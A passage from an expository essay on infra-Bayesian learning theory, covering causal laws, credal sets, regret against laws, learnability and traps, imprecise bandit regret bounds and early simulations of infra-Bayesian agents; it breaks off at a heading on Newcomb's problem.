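For a longer history, we multiply the probabilities of all its observations, each given everything that came before. If the bird chooses at random, we also multiply by the probability of each action. For example, if it first tosses a coin to choose between levers 1 and 2, the history "lever 1, no seeds" has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. These products also determine a unique distribution over infinite histories.

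Let D(μ, π) be the distribution over histories that policy π produces in environment μ. For a set of environments E, the causal law Λ is the rule

Λ(π) = the closed convex hull of all D(μ, π) with μ in E.

In Gelb's example of a law, an agent has two actions, a₀ and a₁, and two possible observations, o₀ and o₁. Its policy starts with a₀. The observation o₀ then has probability 1/12 in one environment and 1 in another. The two distributions over the one-step histories (a₀o₀, a₀o₁, a₁o₀, a₁o₁) are (1/12, 11/12, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0). Their mixtures form a line segment, along which the probability of o₀ ranges from 1/12 to 1.

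A policy that starts with a₁ has its own credal set. If both environments give o₀ probability 1/2 after a₁, this set contains only the distribution (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2). If o₀ is worth 1 and o₁ is worth 0, the lower expectation is 1/12 for starting with a₀ and 1/2 for starting with a₁, so a maximin agent starts with a₁.

An infrakernel is a continuous map from inputs to credal sets or their generalisations, and causal laws are a special kind of infrakernel. Gelb's example maps each of three people to a credal set over the number of cats they have, which can be zero, one or two. The probability distributions over these three numbers form a triangle. William certainly has two cats, so his credal set is a corner of the triangle. Carl certainly doesn't have two, so his is the opposite side. Amalie could have any of the three numbers, so hers is the whole triangle.

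Two laws can give the same probability bounds for the first step but very different bounds over several steps. Suppose the agent takes a₀ twice. If E contains only the two environments above, and each keeps the same probabilities at every step, then o₁ followed by o₀ has a probability of at most 11/12 × 1/12, or about 0.08. But if E contains every environment in which the probability of o₀ is between 1/12 and 1 at each step, the same sequence can have a probability as high as 11/12. The bound is higher because the larger set includes environments whose probabilities change between steps, whereas the smaller set only represents uncertainty about which fixed environment the agent is in.

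Infra-Bayesians normally consider only deterministic policies. In a known environment, the agent loses no expected reward this way, because randomising amounts to drawing a deterministic policy at random, which on average can't do better than the best deterministic policy. Under a causal law, randomising can help, as the coin toss between two bets did, so the agent needs a random number generator in its environment. Gelb includes one by redefining an action as a choice of settings for the generator, and an observation as the generator's output together with whatever happens next.

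The law then has to specify how far the agent can trust the generator. Allowing randomised policies would mean assuming from the start that the agent has a source of randomness that nothing else can predict or influence.

### Laws that hold in a world the agent can't model

In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy gives the example of an infinite sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0. The odd-numbered bits can form any sequence, including one that no program can compute. The hypothesis "every even bit is 0" corresponds to the set of all distributions that give probability 1 to zeros in the even positions. This set includes the distribution that gives probability 1 to the true sequence, even if the agent could never describe that sequence exactly.

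Filan asks why a Bayesian couldn't simply average over the set. Kosoy answers that any average is a single distribution, so it also gives definite probabilities for the odd bits. For example, a Bayesian who treats the odd bits as tosses of a fair coin is certain that about half of them will be 1 in the long run, which the set does not imply.

A causal law is true of an environment μ if Λ(π) contains D(μ, π) for every policy π. The law is then a coarsening of μ, a description that leaves some of the environment's behaviour open. When a law is true, the expected reward of any policy is at least its lower expectation under the law, because the lower expectation is the minimum over a set that contains the true distribution.

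A law can be true without being useful. Suppose that before each bit in Kosoy's sequence, the agent can guess 0, guess 1 or pass. A correct guess earns 1, a wrong guess earns 0 and a pass earns 0.4. The odd bits may depend on anything, including the agent's guesses. The table shows the long-run average reward of the best policy under each of three laws.

| Law | Best policy under the law | Average guaranteed by the law | Actual average |
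|---|---|---|---|
| Every even bit is 0 | Guess 0 on even steps, pass on odd steps | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Any sequence is possible | Always pass | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Every even bit is 1 | Guess 1 on even steps, pass on odd steps | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The vacuous law, under which any sequence is possible, can never be false, but it gives the agent no reason to do anything except pass. The false law guarantees something that isn't true, although the second bit is enough to refute it. The law that every even bit is 0 captures the regularity the agent can exploit and doesn't constrain the odd bits.

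Bayesians can learn this pattern too if their prior is rich enough. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that a version of Solomonoff's predictor becomes nearly certain of the even bits, however the odd bits behave. But that predictor is not computable, whereas a simple program can use the pattern. The example therefore shows that credal sets are an efficient way to represent partial knowledge, not that exact distributions can never capture it.

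Coarsening can also simplify a model whose details are known but too numerous. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action. According to *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an agent can merge states of such a process and still have guarantees for the full process. Suppose a delivery route has 100 possible traffic conditions, each with its own probability of on-time arrival between 0.6 and 0.9. A coarse model replaces all 100 conditions with one state and the interval from 0.6 to 0.9. Since the true probability is always in that interval, any guarantee in the coarse model also holds in the detailed one.

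The simplification can lead the agent to choose a worse route. If another route has a known probability of 0.7 of being on time, a maximin agent with the coarse model takes it, even if the first route would have been on time 85% of the time.

### Value and regret

To compare policies over infinite histories, we need a total reward. Gelb states the definitions with losses and minimax; replacing each loss with 1 minus the loss gives the rewards and maximin used here. If the rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on lie between 0 and 1, the total reward of a history is

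R = (1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …),

where γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. A larger γ gives more weight to the distant future.

These rewards depend only on the agent's actions and observations. A reader of Gelb's essay objected that this restriction probably excludes most people, because parents don't stop caring about their children when blindfolded.

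The value of a policy under a law is its lower expectation:

V(π, Λ) = min E_P(R), over all distributions P in Λ(π).

Its regret against the law is the difference between the highest value any policy has under the law and its own value:

Reg(π, Λ) = max V(π′, Λ) − V(π, Λ), with the maximum over all policies π′.

In the guessing game, under the law that every even bit is 0, the best policy has a value of about 0.7 when γ is close to 1. Always passing has a value of 0.4, so its regret is about 0.3.

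This regret differs from the one in the minimax regret rule, which compares the agent with someone who knows the true distribution. Someone who knew the odd bits could guess them all and earn 1 at every step, but the agent could never learn to match that if the odd bits follow no pattern. Regret against a law compares two guarantees instead, so it can reach zero even if the agent never learns to predict the odd bits.

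The weaker standard also allows some foolish behaviour. Suppose that under the true law lever 1 pays with a probability of at least 0.3 on every press and lever 2 with a probability of exactly 0.2. A policy presses lever 1, but whenever that lever has paid more than 80 times in a block of 100 presses, it spends the next 100 presses on lever 2. Its regret is practically zero, because such a lucky block almost never occurs when lever 1 pays with probability 0.3, and if an adversary arranged one, the agent would gain far more from it than it later lost on lever 2. But if lever 1 pays with probability 0.9, the policy averages only about 0.55. A sensible learning algorithm would have no reason to behave like this, but low regret alone doesn't rule it out.

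An infra-Bayesian agent usually has a prior over several laws. If w(Λ) is the prior weight of a law, the average regret of a policy is

Σ w(Λ) Reg(π, Λ), summed over all laws in the class.

An optimal policy for the prior minimises this average. It also maximises the weighted average of the values V(π, Λ), because the best achievable value under each law doesn't depend on the policy the agent follows.

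### Why an optimal policy exists

If there are infinitely many policies, there might be no best one, because each could be worse than some other. Gelb proves that a best policy exists when the sets of actions and observations are finite, by showing that a policy's value is continuous and that the set of policies is compact.

Continuity follows from discounting, as in the earlier example of two policies that agree for 100 steps. If two policies make the same choices for the first T steps, their expected rewards in any environment differ by at most γ^T. Their lower expectations therefore also differ by at most γ^T, and so do the weighted averages under a prior.

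To prove compactness, take any infinite sequence of policies. There are finitely many possible first actions, so infinitely many of the policies share one. Among those, infinitely many also agree on what to do after each possible first observation. Continuing this way gives a subsequence that converges to a policy. If the values of the policies in the original sequence approach the highest possible value, continuity implies that the limiting policy attains it.

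The proof doesn't give a practical way to find this policy. With two actions and two observations, a deterministic policy for ten steps consists of 1,023 choices, one for each possible sequence of observations so far, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies to compare.

### When the agent can learn

Even an optimal policy may have high regret, because the agent might never learn enough to do well. A class of laws is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, whose regret against every law in the class approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. The policy may change with γ because an agent that cares about a longer future can explore for longer and still have low regret.

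Suppose the agent has two levers and two laws. Under law A, lever 1 gives a reward with probability at least 0.6 on every press, whatever has happened before, and lever 2 may do anything. Law B is the same with the levers swapped. The agent could press lever 1 for 1,000 steps, keep pressing it until the fraction of its presses that gave a reward is clearly below 0.6, and then switch to lever 2 for good.

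If law A is true, the agent will probably never switch. If law B is true, lever 1 may give high rewards for a while and then stop, but the agent switches once the average drops too far. Lever 1 may also keep giving about 0.6 forever. The agent then never discovers that law A is false, but loses almost nothing as a result. A learning agent therefore only has to earn nearly as much as the true law guarantees, even if it never identifies that law.

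The 1,000-step test can add at most 1 − γ¹⁰⁰⁰ to the agent's regret, which is about 0.63 when γ is 0.999 but only 0.01 when γ is 0.99999. If the agent lengthens the test and requires a smaller gap before switching as γ approaches 1, its regret against both laws goes to 0.

Gelb proves that if a countable class of laws is learnable and the prior gives every law in it a positive weight, then the optimal policies for that prior also learn the class. The argument starts with some family of policies that learns the class, and takes any small number ε:

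1. Choose finitely many laws so that the remaining ones have a total weight below ε/2. Regret never exceeds 1, so the remaining laws add less than ε/2 to the average regret.
2. Bring γ close enough to 1 that the regret against each of the chosen laws is below ε/2. The average regret is then below ε.
3. The optimal policy's average regret is no higher, so it is also below ε. If a law has weight w, the optimal policy's regret against it is therefore below ε/w, which goes to 0 as ε does.

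The last step requires positive weights. A law with zero weight adds nothing to the average regret, so an optimal policy could do as badly as possible under it. Small weights also weaken the guarantee for any particular γ. For example, an average regret of 0.001 implies a regret of at most 0.1 under a law with weight 0.01, but implies nothing about a law with weight 0.0001.

The class must be countable because no prior can give positive weight to uncountably many laws. At most ten laws can have a weight of at least 1/10, at most a hundred can have a weight of at least 1/100, and so on, so we can list all the laws with positive weight. This restriction is mild for credal sets. If a lever's lowest probability of paying is irrational, a law with a slightly lower rational bound is still true and guarantees almost as much, whereas an exact hypothesis with a slightly different probability would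 be false.

The theorem covers environments that the agent can't describe, provided at least one law in the class is true of them. As γ approaches 1, the agent's expected reward in such an environment is at least the best value available under the true law, minus a regret that goes to 0. If several laws in the class are true, this bound holds for the one that guarantees the most reward. The theorem doesn't establish how fast the agent learns, which requires numerical regret bounds.

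### Traps

Learnability fails when the agent can make an irreversible mistake before it has the evidence to avoid it. Gelb takes an example from Hutter in which the first action determines every later reward. In one environment, going left leads to heaven, where the reward is 1 at every step, and going right leads to hell, where it is always 0. In a second environment, the directions are reversed.

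An agent that considers both environments possible must choose before it sees anything. If it goes left, its regret is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other, whatever γ is. Tossing a fair coin gives a regret of 1/2 in both. No family of policies has a regret that approaches 0 in both environments, so the class is not learnable. The agent still has an optimal policy for any prior. With probabilities of 0.4 for the original environment and 0.6 for the reversed one, it goes right, but its average regret is 0.4 for every γ.

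If hell lasted only 1,000 steps and the agent could then choose again, the regret from a wrong choice would be 1 − γ¹⁰⁰⁰, which goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. The theorem would apply, although an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would lose almost all of its achievable reward by choosing wrongly.

Putting both environments into a single causal law makes the class learnable, but only trivially. Whichever action the agent takes first, the worst case is hell, so every deterministic policy has a value of 0 and a regret of 0. Low regret is therefore informative only if the law also guarantees a worthwhile reward.

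Traps make both Bayesian and infra-Bayesian learning difficult. An agent acting in the real world may destroy itself, or something it can't replace, the first time it tries an action. Assuming a hypothesis class without traps is reasonable when the agent is choosing among slot machines, but much less so when some of its options are dangerous.

### Why put exact probabilities over laws?

In a discussion of Gelb's essays, a reader asked why infra-Bayesians average over laws with an exact prior but then assume the worst within each law. If the true environment is too complicated to be among the agent's hypotheses, it seems odd to claim exact probabilities for the laws that describe it.

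Kosoy replied that average and worst-case regret are both standard measures in reinforcement learning, and that her definitions extend them to laws. Average regret measures how far a policy falls short of one that already knows which law is true, so it is a natural measure of the policy's ability to learn. But the theory doesn't depend on average regret, and her papers bound the largest regret against any law in a class.

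She also suggested replacing the exact prior with a credal set of priors over the laws. If the set contains only one prior, the highest average regret across the set is just the average regret under that prior. If it contains every prior, the highest average regret is the largest regret against any single law, because some prior puts all its weight on that law.

Kosoy gave two answers when the reader asked what could justify an exact prior over laws. One is to start with a prior over exact hypotheses that favours simple ones but includes some too complicated to compute with, then replace each hypothesis with a manageable law that coarsens it and takes on its probability. The other is to treat the prior as a way of demanding low regret against all or most laws while asking less of the agent under complicated ones, which take longer to learn.

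Treating the prior as a set of demands is the better defence, because laws can overlap. "Every even bit is 0" and "every fourth bit is 0" are both true of Kosoy's sequence, so the probabilities that laws are true needn't add up to 1, whereas prior weights must. This is not a contradiction if the weights only express how much the designers care about regret under each law. The learning theorem also requires only positive weights.

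This defence is weaker when the agent has little time to learn or may face traps. In the choice between heaven and hell, changing the weights from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.6 and 0.4 reverses the agent's first action, which it cannot undo. The designers then need to justify the specific weights, as they would with an ordinary Bayesian prior.

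## Regret bounds and simulations

The learning theorem for causal laws shows that an agent's regret will eventually approach zero, but it doesn't limit how long this takes, and an agent that needs a billion steps to learn is of little use. A regret bound is an upper limit on how much reward an agent can lose while it learns. Infra-Bayesians have proved most of their bounds for bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly from the same options.

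### Bandits with exact probabilities

Bandit problems take their name from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In each of N rounds, the agent pulls one of several arms and receives a reward, which we can scale to lie between −1 and 1. In the simplest version, each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards that the agent doesn't know. The agent's expected regret is N times the best arm's expected reward, minus the agent's expected total reward.

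One standard algorithm, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), pulls the arm with the highest value of

average reward so far + 2√(ln N / t),

where t is the number of times the agent has already pulled that arm. With N = 1,000, an arm that has averaged 0.2 over 100 pulls scores 0.73. An arm that has averaged 0 over ten pulls scores 1.66, so the agent pulls that one. If its optimism is justified, it earns a high reward. If not, further pulls bring the score down.

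Kosoy cites a bound of 8√(KN ln N) + 3K for UCB's regret over N rounds with K arms. With two arms, the average regret per round is at most 0.34 over 10,000 rounds and 0.04 over a million. No algorithm can guarantee a regret below √(KN)/10, so worst-case regret must grow at least in proportion to √N.

These bounds are useless with infinitely many arms, unless some rule relates the arms' expected rewards. In a linear bandit, for example, an arm's expected reward is a linear function of its features, so pulling one arm gives the agent information about others.

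Adversarial bandits do not assume that each arm has a fixed reward distribution. Rewards can change from round to round in response to the agent's past actions, and the agent tries to do almost as well as the best single arm in hindsight. But with infinitely many arms, the reward in each round must still vary with the arm in some regular way.

### Credal sets for the arms

In the imprecise bandit of Kosoy's 2024 thesis, each arm has a fixed credal set over outcomes. The agent has a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set to every arm, and it doesn't know which hypothesis is true. Each round has three steps:

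1. The agent pulls an arm.
2. An adversary, who can see which arm the agent pulled, picks any distribution from that arm's credal set.
3. The agent observes an outcome drawn from that distribution and works out its reward.

The adversary represents whatever the hypothesis does not specify and need not be a real opponent. It can pick a different distribution each time the agent pulls the same arm.

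Kosoy illustrates this with a city's traffic lights. One road runs from a residential area to the beach and another from the same area to the cinema. A third road crosses both. Each day, an algorithm sets how long the lights stay green and red at the two crossings, then counts the trips on each road. The reward is minus the total time drivers spend waiting at red lights.

Kosoy assumes that the expected number of trips on the crossing road and the expected total of beach and cinema trips are unknown constants. How the residents divide their trips between the beach and the cinema is unknown and may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves. A small change to the lights might abruptly change everyone's plans. A bandit with fixed distributions can't describe this, and an adversarial bandit can't handle such irregular responses to infinitely many settings.

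Suppose that beach and cinema trips average 0.9 in total and trips on the crossing road average 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the maximum for a road. A driver's average wait at a light is the fraction of time that it's red multiplied by half the length of the red phase. If the red phase for leisure traffic always lasts 20 seconds, three possible settings give these expected rewards:

| Green phase for leisure traffic | Everyone goes to the beach | Everyone goes to the cinema | Lower expectation |
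|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds at both crossings | −5.5 | −5.5 | −5.5 |
| 30 seconds at the beach crossing, 20 at the other | −5.0 | −5.9 | −5.9 |
| 30 seconds at both crossings | −5.4 | −5.4 | −5.4 |

The third setting has the best guarantee. If these were the only settings, an algorithm that knew both averages would choose it, and Kosoy's definition of regret would compare a learning algorithm with that guarantee:

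regret = N × (highest lower expectation of any arm) − (expected total reward against the worst adversary).

Like regret against a law, Kosoy's definition of regret compares the agent with a guarantee, which is a weaker target than the best arm in hindsight. If everyone goes to the beach every day, the second setting would have earned −5.0 a day, but an algorithm that earns −5.4 a day has no regret by her definition. She accepts the weaker target in exchange for assuming so little about how outcomes depend on the arm.

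### The IUCB algorithm

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB ("imprecise UCB"), works for hypotheses that consist of linear equations about the expected outcome. "Beach trips plus cinema trips average 0.9" is one such equation, and the credal set contains every distribution that satisfies it. Such an equation can also fix a conditional probability. In Kosoy's medical example, a doctor adjusts the doses of several drugs. Two of the patient's symptoms depend on the doses and a few unknown numbers, while nobody can predict a third.

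The algorithm repeats the following cycle:

1. Among the hypotheses not yet ruled out, find the one that promises the highest guaranteed reward.
2. Pull the best arm under that hypothesis repeatedly and average the outcomes.
3. After each pull, measure how far each remaining hypothesis is from fitting the average. Stop pulling when √τ times the largest of these distances reaches 2(D_Z + 1)η. Here τ is the number of pulls in this cycle, D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses and η is a parameter that controls how cautiously the algorithm rejects hypotheses.
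4. Rule out every hypothesis whose distance exceeds η/√τ, and start a new cycle.

As a simplified example, suppose the total of leisure trips is the only unknown, D_Z = 2, η = 2, and distance is the difference between the hypothesis and the observed average. The most optimistic hypothesis is that nobody travels, because then nobody waits. If trips average 0.6, that hypothesis is off by 0.6, and the cycle ends after 400 days. The algorithm then keeps only the values from 0.5 to 0.7. If the average stays at 0.6, the next cycle lasts 14,400 days, 36 times as long, and leaves the values from about 0.583 to 0.617, a range one-sixth as wide.

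The agent can be optimistic about which hypothesis is true while still assuming the worst about the adversary. As long as the true hypothesis has not been ruled out, the most optimistic remaining hypothesis predicts at least as much reward as the true one. If the outcomes fit the optimistic hypothesis, the agent earns roughly the predicted reward, so its regret is small. If they don't fit, the agent may be losing reward, but it is also collecting the evidence that will rule the hypothesis out. Kosoy proves that this can happen only about D_Z² times, up to logarithmic factors, before the remaining errors are too small to matter much.

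### What the bound depends on

With a suitable η, the expected regret of IUCB is of order

(R/S) × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √N,

ignoring logarithms and a smaller term, D_Z² × C, that doesn't grow with √N. The symbols have the following meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of rounds |
| D_Z | Dimension of the space of hypotheses, roughly the number of unknown quantities |
| D_W | Number of independent equations that each hypothesis imposes on the expected outcome |
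| R | Size of the largest hypothesis, in a norm based on how strongly its equations respond to outcomes |
| S | Sine of the angle at which the equations cut the boundary of the set of possible outcomes |
| C | Difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards |

R grows when the same change to a hypothesis greatly alters the predictions for some arms but barely alters them for others. Pulling one arm may then reveal little about another. Multiplying an equation by a constant changes R without changing the equation's solutions, so the bound is tightest with the scaling that makes R smallest.

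S can be illustrated with outcomes that lie in a disc of radius 1, where each hypothesis restricts the expected outcome to a straight line across the disc. If the line passes through the centre, moving it by 0.01 hardly changes the part inside the disc. If the line is 0.99 from the centre, the part inside is 0.28 long, and moving the line outwards by 0.01 shrinks it to a single point. In the second case, a tiny error in the line's position becomes a large error about what the adversary can do. Kosoy's results guarantee that S is 1 for the line through the centre, but for the line near the edge they guarantee only that S is at least 0.14. When outcomes are discrete and a hypothesis fixes the probability of a single event, S is always 1. If the hypothesis fixes the probabilities of k logically independent events, S is at least 1/k.

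The number of arms doesn't appear in the bound, because the algorithm pulls only arms that are best under some hypothesis.

When regret grows in proportion to √N, the average loss per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The bound is also proportional to D_Z², so doubling the dimension quadruples it, and the agent then needs 16 times as many rounds to reach the same average loss.

Kosoy also proves a bound that grows only with the logarithm of N, for classes of hypotheses with a gap. Suppose the agent pulls an arm because an optimistic hypothesis recommends it, and the arm is not the best one under the true hypothesis. The class has a gap g if the two hypotheses' credal sets for that arm are always at least g apart, measured between their closest members. The adversary then can't hide the mistake, because no distribution fits both hypotheses. The bound is of order

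(R²/S²) × D_W^(5/3) × D_Z⁴ × (ln N)/g.

Increasing the number of rounds N from 10,000 to a million multiplies √N by 10 but ln N by only 1.5. But the condition is hard to meet, because credal sets often overlap and an adversary can stay in the overlap indefinitely.

### Lower bounds and the trouble with inequalities

Ordinary linear bandits are a special case of Kosoy's setting, so their lower bound applies to it too and rules out any general upper bound that grows more slowly than D_Z√N. Kosoy's further examples show that an upper bound proportional to √N must also grow at least as fast as the cube root of R and at least almost as fast as 1/√S. Her own upper bound grows in proportion to R and 1/S, so there is room for improvement. She doesn't know whether D_W needs to appear in the bound.

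The example for S also shows why IUCB requires equations. As S approaches zero, each hypothesis turns into an inequality. Outcomes are then points y in a ball of radius 1 in D dimensions, and the hypothesis is that y extends at most 1/2 in some hidden direction u. The agent chooses a direction x, and its reward is x · y, the distance that y extends in that direction. The best choice is the direction opposite to u, which guarantees a reward of at least −1/2.

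Suppose the adversary always responds to x with the outcome −0.51x, if the hypothesis permits it. The agent's reward is then −0.51, which is 0.01 below the guarantee. The hypothesis forbids this response only if x is within about 11° of the best direction, so each time the agent receives this reward, it learns only that the best direction isn't within about 11° of the one it tried. That rules out about 1% of the possible directions in three dimensions, and about six in a hundred million in ten dimensions.

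Kosoy balances the loss per round against the amount the agent learns and derives a regret of at least order N^((D−3)/(D−1)). With 21 dimensions this is N^0.9, so playing ten times as many rounds reduces the average loss by only about a fifth. If the hypothesis had been the equation u · y = 1/2, each observed average would have given the agent an equation for u, and a few different equations would have determined u.

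A similar difficulty arises in a simpler problem with no actions or probabilities. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a learner that predicts a set of possible labels for each item it sees. One example is predicting a car's motion from the laws of physics without assuming anything about the driver. A prediction is correct if it contains the label that occurs and no label that is impossible under the true hypothesis.

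Suppose there are 1,000 items, one of which always has the label 1, while the rest can have either 0 or 1. The learner doesn't know which item is special. If it always predicts "0 or 1", it will be wrong every time the special item comes up and will never find out. To avoid this, it has to predict "1" for each item until it sees a 0, so it can make 999 mistakes. In the ordinary theory, where each hypothesis gives every item one label, a learner with 1,000 hypotheses never needs to make more than ten mistakes. Kosoy proves that, depending on the class of hypotheses, the worst-case number of mistakes stays bounded, grows roughly as √N or grows in proportion to N. In the ordinary theory, only the first and last are possible.

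### A more general theory

Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended the analysis beyond linear equations by allowing each hypothesis to assign any credal set to each action. An action can also be a policy for an entire episode, so the theory covers agents that repeatedly perform a task of fixed length. One of the paper's examples is a household robot that can predict its own movements fairly well with exact probabilities but can describe people's behaviour only with a set of distributions.

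The theory uses a quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues developed for exact hypotheses. At each step, a good agent should either earn nearly as much as it could or learn something that distinguishes its hypotheses. The coefficient measures how badly an agent can fail at both. Let Q be the agent's current estimate, M a hypothesis and p the agent's distribution over actions a. A simplified form of the coefficient is

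min over p of max over M of [V(M) − E_p(V_Q(a))], over those M with E_p(d²(Q(a) → M(a))) ≤ ε².

V(M) is the highest reward that M guarantees, and V_Q(a) is the reward that the estimate guarantees for action a. The condition selects hypotheses that the agent would struggle to tell apart from its estimate. The distance d is measured only from the estimate's credal set to the hypothesis's, unlike the Hausdorff distance, which covers both directions. For example, an estimate that a coin is fair is at distance 0 from the hypothesis that its bias is between 0.3 and 0.7, because tosses of a fair coin will never contradict that hypothesis.

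Appel and Kosoy replace the sharp cutoff at ε² with a gradual one, so a hypothesis at a squared distance of 2ε² still counts at half weight. They prove that regret over T rounds is at most 2T times the resulting "fuzzy" coefficient, plus terms for errors in the agent's estimates. If the coefficient shrinks like some power of ε and the estimates are good enough, regret grows more slowly than T. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve regret of order T^q for any q below 1. The upper and lower bounds don't always match; when the coefficient shrinks like √ε, for instance, the upper bound is of order T^(3/4) and the lower bound is of order T^(1/2).

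The estimates come from an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against the market's forecast whenever the forecast lies outside the hypothesis's credal set. The algorithm chooses the forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome. If the forecast kept contradicting the true hypothesis, that hypothesis's bettor would eventually have more money than the whole market, which is impossible. With 1,000 hypotheses, the total squared error relative to the true hypothesis stays below about 12.2 with 99% probability, however many rounds there are.

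The market also needs a pessimist who bets that rewards will be lower than forecast. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm's average reward is at least 0.7, and the actual average is 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 is consistent with this hypothesis, so the trader who bets on the hypothesis has no reason to bet against the forecast. But an agent that relied on the forecast would keep overvaluing the arm.

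For Kosoy's linear bandits, the new theory reduces the factor D_Z² to D_Z, which matches the lower bound. Doubling the dimension now requires four times as many rounds rather than 16.

The other main application is to robust Markov decision processes, where each state and action leads to a credal set over the next state and reward. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, regret over T episodes is at most of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithms. Yi Tian and colleagues previously obtained a bound of H²(SAT²)^(1/3). The new bound grows more slowly with T, but faster with the number of states. One factor of H in the old bound comes from allowing larger total rewards. If we remove it and ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes for ten states and four actions.

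This application also shows that low regret is sometimes possible with inequalities. The algorithm replaces each hypothesis with simpler ones that set a minimum for an expected value, and it still achieves regret of order √T. This works because there are finitely many states and actions, whereas Kosoy's difficult example has a continuum of directions to try.

Tian and colleagues showed that in some robust decision processes, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Appel and Kosoy cite this result to explain why they chose a weaker target, which is therefore sometimes the only realistic one.

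### The cost of computation

A regret bound doesn't limit the computation an algorithm needs in each round, which may be impractical. Kosoy's thesis leaves open whether efficient algorithms exist, and the algorithms from 2025 are not efficient. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) call these problems robust bandits and give the first efficient algorithm for a special case. In this case, the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations. The algorithm has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of rounds.

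In a simpler version of their algorithm, the agent keeps an ellipsoid containing the combinations of arm and average outcome that it considers possible. The ellipsoid starts small, so the agent assumes that the adversary can do very little and overestimates what each arm guarantees. In each block of n pulls, the agent uses the most promising arm, then enlarges the ellipsoid if the average outcome falls outside it. The agent never needs to learn about options that the adversary doesn't use. Over T pulls, the regret is of order n + T/√n, so setting n to T^(2/3) gives a regret of order T^(2/3).

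Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalisations of their special case are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for any of them could also be used to efficiently solve many problems that computer scientists believe are intractable.

### Simulated agents

Aryal and colleagues published the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent in May 2026. The agent uses the update with offsets and handles only stateless tasks, in which actions don't affect later rounds. To check the implementation, they gave the agent a single distribution instead of a set, and it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in four two-armed bandits.

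The first test of Knightian uncertainty uses a two-armed bandit. One arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change arbitrarily within these ranges at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. If the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, it earns 0.3 less per round than it would from the first arm. A Bayesian who is sure that the first arm is better would earn 0.5 less per round than the second arm pays if the true probabilities were 0.3 and 0.8.

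But Aryal and colleagues gave that Bayesian a prior that put all its probability on one corner of the range of possible environments. They acknowledge that with a uniform prior, the second arm would have the higher average, 0.6 against 0.5, and the Bayesian would make the same choice as maximin. The test shows that a bad prior can lead to bad choices, which a Bayesian wouldn't dispute. The infra-Bayesian agent also learns nothing here and would stay with the second arm however high the first arm's rewards were.

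The second test allows some learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 0.7 arm is also a trap that occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The Bayesian agents assign a prior probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent treats whether it is risky as Knightian uncertainty. The table compares the infra-Bayesian agent with a Bayesian agent that always picks the arm with the highest expected reward.

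| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 0.99 for risky | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 for risky | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 for risky | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The figures fit runs of 100 steps in which the trap has a 1% chance of going off at each pull. Each pull of the trapped arm then adds an average of 9.6 to the regret, so a median regret of 9.6 means one pull of that arm, and 609.6 means 63 or 64 pulls. In the mostly safe worlds, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4, so the infra-Bayesian agent's median of 39.6 means it chose the worse arm 99 times out of 100.

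The Bayesian agent that failed was almost certain that the world was safe, when it was almost certainly risky. If an agent gives probability q to the world being risky, the better-paying arm has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10q, compared with 0.3 for the other, so the agent avoids the trap whenever q is above 0.04. A Bayesian who started with even odds would therefore have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent.

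Thompson sampling, which means acting on hypotheses drawn at random, barely helped the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior. The agent's catastrophe rate was still 0.645.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* supports a narrower claim than its title. Its results indicate that maximin protects an agent whose designers would otherwise have badly underestimated a danger, but gives up a lot of reward when the danger is rare. The infra-Bayesian agent only matches a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior. Its designers also had to tell it that a trap was possible and which arm would have it, so the test environment was within its hypotheses.

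Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This is partly because they compare the agent with one that knows the true environment. By Kosoy's definition, always pulling the second arm in the interval test has no regret, since no policy can guarantee more than 0.4. The simulations still don't test the √N bounds, because the agent doesn't run IUCB or any later algorithm.

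### Newcomb's problem

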